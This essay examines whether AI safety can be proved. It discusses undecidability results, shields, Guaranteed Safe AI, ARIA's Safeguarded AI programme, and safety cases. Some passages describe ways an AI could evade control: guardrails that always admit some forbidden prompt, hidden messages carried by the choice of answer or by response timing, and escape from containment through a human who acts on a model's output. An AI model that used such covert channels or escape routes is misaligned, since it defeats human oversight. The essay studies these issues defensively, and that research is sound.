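| The chance of breaking the rule is below 1% for every possible prompt | No proof |
| The chance of a catastrophic action is below one in a billion | No proof, and no reliable way to estimate it from the weights |
| The model is honest, or has no hidden goal | No proof, and no agreed specification to prove |

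Even the claim about a single prompt becomes harder to prove when the model works as an agent. BEAVER can calculate the probability of a reply because the model's probabilities determine every token in it. An agent's next action also depends on the web pages, error messages and answers from people that it reads. To put an upper limit on the probability that an agent will upload the passwords, a verifier would need the probability of each of those texts. The model's weights don't contain that information, so an engineer would have to supply it in an environment model.

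## Do the limits of computation rule such proofs out?

Better verifiers may eventually prove more about frontier models. But some researchers argue that no verifier will ever be able to prove the most important guarantees, because of mathematical results from the 1930s about what programs can determine about other programs.

### A checker for every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose someone wrote one that could, called H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when it receives its own text as input. If the prediction is "stops", D runs forever; otherwise it stops. When D receives its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

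Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to harmful machines. Suppose a checker could decide, for every possible robot program, whether the robot will ever drive into the road. For any program P, we could build a robot that runs P on a sealed computer and then drives into the road. P can't move the robot, so the robot enters the road if and only if P stops. The checker's answer would therefore also tell us whether P stops. No program can decide that for every P, so no such checker exists.

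For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. P stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is false. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether this robot is safe.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever without producing anything has the property, and some program Q lacks it. For any program P, we can build a new program that silently runs P and then behaves like Q. The new program lacks the property if P stops and has it if P runs forever, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that produces nothing lacks the property, the same argument works with a Q that has it. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than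 1,000 lines.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the argument to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. They assume that it can run any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. To contain it, a control program would have to block it whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

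### Proofs about one program

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge in their description of the halting problem, so it doesn't affect the proof that the parcel robot stops before the kerb.

The ability to run any program doesn't make a machine's behaviour unprovable either. Suppose the last line of the robot's code reduces any commanded force above 50 newtons to 50. An engineer could prove the force limit from that line alone, whether the robot runs the Goldbach search or any other program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove from Turing's and Gödel's work that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Much of such a system's behaviour may be unpredictable, but the force limit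 shows that some of it can still be predictable.

A checker can also avoid having to solve the halting problem by blocking every program it fails to prove harmless. The control program that Alfonseca and colleagues consider can't do this, because it must allow every harmless program to run. A checker that could would block the robot with the Goldbach search, but nobody needs that robot. Any sound checker will block some harmless programs, but these need not include the ones people want.

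Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that such programs would be useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. Their claim about usefulness does not follow from the theorem. They are probably right that nobody could verify everything done by a machine that could help with these problems. But engineers can sometimes restrict a machine's actions without restricting its calculations, as they did with the force limit.

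They also point out that even tiny programs are hard to predict. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Their 2016 preprint reports that one machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and that nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a proof checked by computer. No general method can decide whether machines of every size stop, but people were able to decide it for all five-state machines by finding arguments that suited them.

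Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the preprint, with less emphasis than they could have given it, that billions of programs run without any proof that they are safe. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway, with good reason. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle that question.

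### Machines with limited memory

Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A sealed computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker can therefore run it for 2^M steps, and if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

Checking every state is often impractical. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about a millisecond for 20 bits of memory, 37 years for 60 bits and 38 million years for 80 bits. Even a cheap phone has billions of bits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking a single finite system can be intractable in the worst case, even with cleverer methods.

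But a proof can cover many states at once. The kerb proof covers every possible distance from the kerb with a few lines of arithmetic. Verifiers for small networks handle infinitely many inputs by splitting them into cases, although their task is NP-complete in general. Whether a proof is feasible depends on the system's size and on whether it has structure the proof can use.

### Designs that always stop

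*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. Instead, they should start with components they have proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. For example, if two steering programs each keep a robot's speed below 1 metre per second, a program that switches between them does too, but one that adds their commanded speeds together could exceed the limit. A few components and safe ways of combining them can produce an unlimited number of proved systems.

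Melo and colleagues also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. An ordinary neural network does so because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle run the network and the judge on all 2^L inputs.

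Since that is rarely feasible, they propose running the judge each time the network is used. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes one that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned.

The guarantee can fail when developers put the network in a loop, as they do to build an agent. Each call to a language model ends, but the agent might go on calling it forever, and a judge that waits for the final result would never get one. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a steadily rising penalty for time. If no outcome is worth more than 10 points and each minute subtracts 1 point, the penalty exceeds any possible gain after ten minutes.

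The counter is much safer because it sits in the surrounding code and works regardless of what the agent has learned. If developers instead used the time penalty as a training reward, the agent might learn to pursue something else, like the robot that heads for lamps.

Stopping is also neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety. An agent can publish a list of passwords in three steps and then stop. The vancomycin proof, by contrast, covers an unlimited number of doses, because it shows that each dose leaves the patient below the ceiling. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and that developers could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned one. They also say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. The parcel robot's judge would need a substitute action that is always acceptable, and even standing still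 can be dangerous on a ramp.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that their approach gives a guarantee for only one finite system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary requirement holds in every finite structure, so no checker could certify safety across all possible hardware configurations. The objection is correct, but the parcel company needs a proof only about the robots it owns. The objection matters more if a robot can redesign itself.

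### Facts too complicated to prove

A different argument for impossibility uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because a program usually has to list them all.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes a system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string, x. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of all strings of that length describe behaviour that complies with the policy. Many of these strings must then be very complex, since there are too few short programs to produce them all.

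His theorem concerns any sound proof system whose proofs a program can list. Above some value of n, the system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

To see why, suppose it could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. We could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, then outputs the x it is about. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to write down n. Then about 10,020 bits are enough to produce x, although the system has proved that this takes more than a million. A sound system proves nothing false, so it can't prove such a statement.

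The argument is valid, but it has little to do with compliance. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system can't establish that any particular string has very high complexity. Hasan's statement is unprovable for the same reason, and would still be unprovable if we replaced "complies with the policy" with "1 + 1 = 2".

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy limits the robot's commanded force to 50 newtons, the input is a camera image with millions of unpredictable bits, and the output is 30 newtons. A verifier only has to confirm that 30 is less than 50. It can make the same comparison for every compliant case, however complex the image. The example also meets Hasan's assumption that a fixed share of all cases comply. The same holds for any policy that a program can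 check, since running the program on a compliant case proves that it complies.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but it depends on compliance being provable in complex cases.

### A theorem about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar argument about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from responding to forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Roughly, if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

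Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. He argues that a policy that forbids any prompts must forbid infinitely many, because every forbidden prompt has longer versions that are also forbidden. His theorem is that every checker will be unable to verify some truth related to the forbidden prompts. He infers that every policy will let some forbidden prompts through. NIST's June 2026 announcement presents this as a proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

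However, the unverifiable truth in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n. This statement concerns the prompt's complexity, as in Hasan's theorem, which Vassilev's work inspired. A filter can block a prompt without determining its complexity.

An example shows that the general claim is too strong. Suppose a parcel company's assistant accepts only 200 fixed questions, such as "Where is my parcel?", and blocks everything else. If people have checked that none of the 200 is forbidden, an engineer can prove that no forbidden prompt will get through. This assistant is much less useful than one that accepts ordinary language, but the theorem does not require the assistant to be useful.

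Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. One case in that proof relies on the checker being unable to verify a false statement, but a good checker should not verify false statements. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would also work in principle, although there are far too many prompts for anyone to write it.

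It is still plausible that no guardrail for open-ended conversation will stop every attack, but the best evidence is the long record of successful attacks that Vassilev cites. There is also no mathematical definition of a harmful request that a proof could use. NIST advises organisations to keep searching for weaknesses, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. This advice is sound whether or not the theorem supports it. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

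### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a robot's current program may not apply after the robot changes that program. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some further conditions no checker can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status, with safe programs staying safe and unsafe ones staying unsafe. This is another application of Rice's theorem.

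Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But suppose the robot can rewrite its route planner every night but cannot alter the line of code that limits its force. Its behaviour keeps changing, yet an engineer can still prove that no version will exceed 50 newtons. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the rewrites never turn a program that respects the limit into one that breaks it.

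He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, since a supervisor capable of the job would itself need a supervisor. This objection is fair if the supervisor has to work out everything the first system might do. It doesn't apply to a small program that checks proofs, like Lean's kernel, which can be far less capable than the system that wrote the proofs.

### Trusting a successor

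A harder problem arises if a robot must prove that its successor will be safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb creates an obstacle for the most straightforward design.

Let T be a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic, and S any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. This follows from another result of Gödel's, that no such system can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. "S is false" therefore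 contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

T therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would prove S even when S is "0 = 1".

Suppose a robot acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The robot knows that the successor will cross a bridge only if T proves that crossing is safe. To approve the successor, the robot must prove in T that if T proves crossing is safe, then crossing is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that crossing is safe. The robot would therefore have to check every action of the successor in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can handle situations the robot didn't foresee.

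The successor may still be safe, and an engineer may be able to prove it by using a stronger system, T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. The robot could also use this stronger system and trust a successor that uses T. But that successor could trust only one that uses a still weaker system. A robot that started with ten such extra axioms, each stating that the system below it proves only true statements, would therefore run out of them after ten generations.

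Another approach is to replace proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) report that Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. They prove some basic results for agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

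In the simplest result, an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes every choice in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

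An agent that makes one choice at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore chooses red if q is below one third, although it would do better to choose green both times. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself. To prove that an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues assume that no such problems arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

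They describe their results as mathematical sketches that are far from giving practical advice. Even a complete theorem would show only that an agent keeps its properties, so a robot that heads for lamps might keep doing so in every later version.

Engineers could avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker fixed. The robot could rewrite everything else, but each new version would have to submit a proof for every action to the same checker, which people had decided to trust. The robot wouldn't need to prove that the checker is reliable, just as mathematicians rely on Lean's kernel without a proof in Lean that everything it accepts is true. However, the robot could never replace the checker with a better one. Every proof about an action in the street would also still depend on a model of the street.

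## Can a whole system be proved safe when the AI inside it cannot?

A fixed checker works even if nobody understands the robot whose actions it checks. Engineers can therefore prove what the surrounding program allows a learned network to do without proving anything about the network itself. A line of code that limits a robot's force is a simple example. Many dangers are harder to block, because an action that is harmless in itself can make a later accident unavoidable.

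### A shield for a depot robot

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a method called shielding for reinforcement learning systems. A program called a shield blocks unsafe actions during and after training. Engineers calculate the shield from a specification and a model of the environment, without having to examine the network.

Suppose the parcel robot is driving down an aisle towards a shelf in a depot whose floor is a grid of squares. Its speed is the number of squares it moves per turn, up to 3. Before each turn, the network can raise the speed by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it unchanged. The specification is that the robot never hits the shelf.

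The robot is moving at speed 2 with four free squares between it and the shelf. If it speeds up to 3, it ends the turn with one free square left. On the next turn it can slow only to 2, so it hits the shelf. A program that blocked only immediate collisions would have allowed the robot to speed up, because the collision happens a turn later.

A program finds such moves by working backwards. It first marks every situation in which every available move hits the shelf, such as being next to the shelf at speed 2. It then marks every situation in which each move either hits the shelf or leads to a marked situation, such as being two squares away at speed 3. It repeats this second step until it finds nothing new to mark. The shield blocks every move that hits the shelf or leads to a marked situation.

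Every unmarked situation has at least one move to another unmarked situation, since otherwise the program would have marked it. If the robot starts in an unmarked situation and the shield allows only moves to unmarked situations, the robot never hits the shelf. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it also holds for a robot that is heading for a lamp.

In this aisle, the shield amounts to one rule for each speed:

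| Speed of the next move | Free squares needed on a dry floor | Free squares needed if the wheels may slip once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

At speed 3, for example, the robot moves three squares, then two, then one before it can stop, which makes six.

Suppose someone has spilled soap in the aisle, but the environment model still describes a dry floor. The robot has three free squares, so the shield allows speed 2. The robot moves two squares and brakes to slow to speed 1, but its wheels slip. It continues at speed 2 and hits the shelf. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its guarantee applies only when the floor is dry.

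Engineers could use a more cautious model in which the wheels may slip once, on any turn of the approach. A robot moving at speed 2 might then travel 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 squares before it stops. A shield based on this model makes the robot slower and normally stops it one square short of the shelf, which is a problem if it needs to fetch something. The shield also gives no protection against a second slip. If the model allowed any number of slips, the shield would have to forbid all movement.

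Shields can also restrict what a language model writes. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes "shield layers" that give zero probability to outputs that may break a rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. Grammar suits this method well because a program can check whether text is grammatical without a model of the environment.

Justifying reliance on a shield takes more than predicting accidents. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a system also has to notice when the assumptions behind its safety claim stop being true, and work out what follows. The depot robot could compare how far it moved with how far the model predicted. If it moved two squares when it should have moved one, it could switch to the rules for a slippery floor. But it would detect the soap only by slipping,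 and in the example the slip caused the crash. Monitoring therefore helps only if the engineers leave enough room for the robot to survive the first slip.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the engineers can't rule out a spill, but can show that the risk of a failure is one in a million at each step, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through a million steps without a failure is then

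(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.37,

so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in 28 hours. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1%, the engineers would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in 100 million.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to errors in an environment model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

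The total risk can be much lower if the failures share a cause. If the only danger is that the supplier fitted the wrong brakes, the robot faces the same one-in-a-million risk on its first step and its millionth, and the total is still one in a million. But engineers who don't know how the risks are related can only add them up, and over a million steps the sum is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each guarantee easier to obtain, but the risks still accumulate. Thirty daily approvals that each carry an independent 1% risk of failure give a 26% chance of at least one failure over the month. Renewals reduce that risk only if engineers use them to correct the model.

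### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends the approach from small shields to the most powerful AI systems. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, because tests can miss serious failures. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

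The guarantee's three components are an environment model (the paper's "world model"), a specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. Developers don't have to understand the AI itself, as long as the verifier can check the system or its outputs against the specification.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. In the last column, "fuzzing" means automatically searching for inputs that make the system fail.

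| Grade | Environment model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned model of causes, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of causes that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
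| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Fuzzing from outside the system |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
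| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or above, but a high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, engineers might have a grade 10 proof that a robot never hits anyone in a simulator. If nobody can interpret the simulator, it gets only grade 1, and the proof may not hold on a real street.

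The highest grade for an environment model is also less impressive than it sounds. The 50-newton limit gets that grade only because it restricts the robot's commands, not their effects.

People are usually the hardest part of the surroundings to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could specify a set of things a person might do, without predicting which one they will do. Suppose a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot must be stationary before anyone can reach it. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. The pedestrian could cover a metre in that time, and the two could close another 0.3 metres in the tenth of a second between sensor readings. The robot must therefore start braking when someone is 1.55 metres away.

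This proof needs no psychology, but it doesn't cover a person who sprints, and the robot would hardly move in a crowd. As with the slippery floor, the engineers can make the model more likely to be true by having it allow more behaviour, but this makes the robot less useful.

### Preparing for every plausible world

Engineers may also be unsure which environment model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that would bound the probability of harm across all hypotheses about the world that remain plausible given the evidence. It would block any action that is too risky under the most dangerous of those hypotheses.

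Suppose the robot wants to cross a loading bay, and the limit on risk is one in 1,000:

| Hypothesis about the floor | Probability, given the evidence | Chance of a crash if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.97 | 1 in a million |
| Damp | 0.0295 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Icy | 0.0005 | 1 in 5 |

The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 1 in 7,700, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot cross. A guardrail that used the worst plausible hypothesis would block it, because the floor might be icy.

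The designers still have to choose a cut-off for "plausible", and they can use a theorem about Bayesian updating to do so. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls to δ × w or below is at most δ. Suppose every hypothesis started with a probability of at least 0.01, and the designers choose δ = 0.01. They can then ignore any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.0001, with at most a 1% chance of ever discarding the true one. Eight safe crossings by a test vehicle would push "icy" below the cut-off, and the robot could then go.

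However, that 1% is ten times the limit on risk. If the designers wanted at most a one-in-a-million chance of discarding the truth, they would have to keep every hypothesis with a probability above one in 100 million. Some of these would predict enough harm to block nearly every action.

The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. If nobody has included soap, the guardrail may assign a high probability to the floor being dry. A very large list is less likely to omit the true hypothesis, but exact Bayesian calculation over it is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate the calculation, with an error that shrinks as they do more computation. Bengio's group is developing a predictor, Scientist AI, to supply probabilities of this kind.

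### Are the models good enough?

Both approaches need a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that in the near term such descriptions will be far too crude to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies to him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

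Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as his example of crude physics. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Self-driving cars also rely on approximate models, without proof that they won't crash.

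Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. An engineer may be able to guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. The kerb proof and the cautious model of the slippery floor both work this way. But someone still has to establish that the limit is true. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. She acknowledges that this model has no certified limit on its error. She would add a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the real ball doesn't move as the model predicts.

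One commenter on her reply, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But monitoring would still have a purpose, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. The commenter's other complaint, that the proposal is "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it, is harder to answer, though a defender pointed out that the paper was less than a year old at the time.

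Dickson also doubts that anyone can define the harms that matter. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so even a perfect test for fake images would not identify misinformation. Ammann largely concedes this case. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

For machines, she proposes specifying which situations are acceptable in a particular setting instead of defining harm in general. An unverified controller drives while a simpler, trusted one stands by, and a program checks that the trusted controller could still recover after the next couple of steps. In the depot, the trusted controller would just brake. The program would calculate that braking after a move at speed 3 with four free squares would be too late, so it would hand over control before that move. This avoids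 having to verify the first controller over long periods. However, somebody still has to decide what counts as a recovery, and stopping is not always safe, as the robot on the wheelchair ramp showed.

The sharpest disagreement concerns biology. Dalrymple and colleagues list a possible application in which an AI verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

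Ammann would ask the narrower question of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. A program would compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of the surface each time. If none of the pairs allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would err on the side of caution, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would work, but it doesn't cover sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by inserting DNA directly into a cell, which Dickson also mentions. The comparisons are also beyond current abilities, and Ammann accepts that her wider plan is too.

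Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, suggests leaving biology out of the proof. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that a DNA-making machine can make only those sequences. Such a proof could be feasible much sooner, although the board would still have to judge each sequence without a proof.

Dickson's remaining objection to the models is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Ammann answers that a cautious model needs only a range for those conditions. The kerb proof, for example, needs only a minimum starting distance.

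Her answer works when the range of possible outcomes stays small. Braking helps because it brings the robot to rest wherever it started. But if every uncertainty doubles at each step, an error of 1 millimetre grows to more than a metre in ten steps, and the range soon includes both safe and dangerous outcomes. Ammann says the approach is best suited to well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

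A very capable AI might also hide messages to people in its answers. If eight routes are equally good, the choice of route can carry three bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. That would work for some mathematical problems, but few practical requests have exactly one correct answer. For other requests, Ammann suggests that designers could limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. Another commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information.

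Dickson and Ammann agree more than their titles suggest. Both expect formal methods to help with software and other well-understood systems, and neither expects a proof that a chatbot is harmless. They disagree about how much these limited applications can reduce the danger from advanced AI. The workshop participant complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This seems to me the best criticism of the proposal. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees, especially for power grids, water supplies and computer networks, would leave a hostile AI or person with fewer ways to do damage.

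### What happened to the British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, led by David Dalrymple, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper program that can block its actions.

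ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part of this work, with Bengio as the programme's scientific director. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialised team had become less valuable. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded.

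Ammann has since taken over as programme director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. It also says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on.

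An earlier American military research programme is a good precedent for this. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA still plans to move on to physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but its programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning grant before anyone had tried the full design, so these changes don't show that gatekeepers can't work. They do weaken the hope that governments and companies will agree to use gatekeepers soon. The new focus partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. AI has made proofs easier to write, as Ammann expected, but the first target is software, where Dickson already thought proofs were useful. ARIA expects the remaining difficulty to lie increasingly in the specifications and assumptions, which people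 have to check.

### A proof and a safety case

A company that can't prove its system safe may still be able to argue that it is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A proof can form part of one. For the robot at the kerb, the argument might look like this:

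| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| If the brakes and sensor perform as assumed, the robot stops before the kerb | A proof |
| The brakes perform as assumed on wet leaves | Trials on wet leaves |
| The robots on the street run the verified program | Digital signatures and inspections |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A judgement by people who answer for it |

No program can check the whole table the way it can check the proof. The trials might have used the wrong kind of leaves, and the people who judge the risk might be under pressure to approve the launch. A well-organised safety case can therefore still lead to the wrong conclusion. Its advantage is that it includes an open discussion of the assumptions that are taken for granted in a proof.

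OpenAI now wants such arguments for training as well as deployment. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Developers may not know what the next model will be able to do, and they lack the decades of experience with similar designs that aircraft engineers can rely on.

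OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had added safety cases to its processes by November. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment. It runs models on isolated virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet and monitors what the models do. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

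Like the shield, this strategy relies on the model's surroundings for protection, not on the model itself, but the evidence is different. If the strongest models fail to escape, OpenAI learns only that those attempts failed, whereas a proof about the barrier would cover every attempt allowed by the proof's description of the environment. A verified firewall could eventually supply such a proof for one part of the barrier, but the proof would not cover an employee who reads a model's output, believes it and carries out its instructions on a computer outside the barrier.
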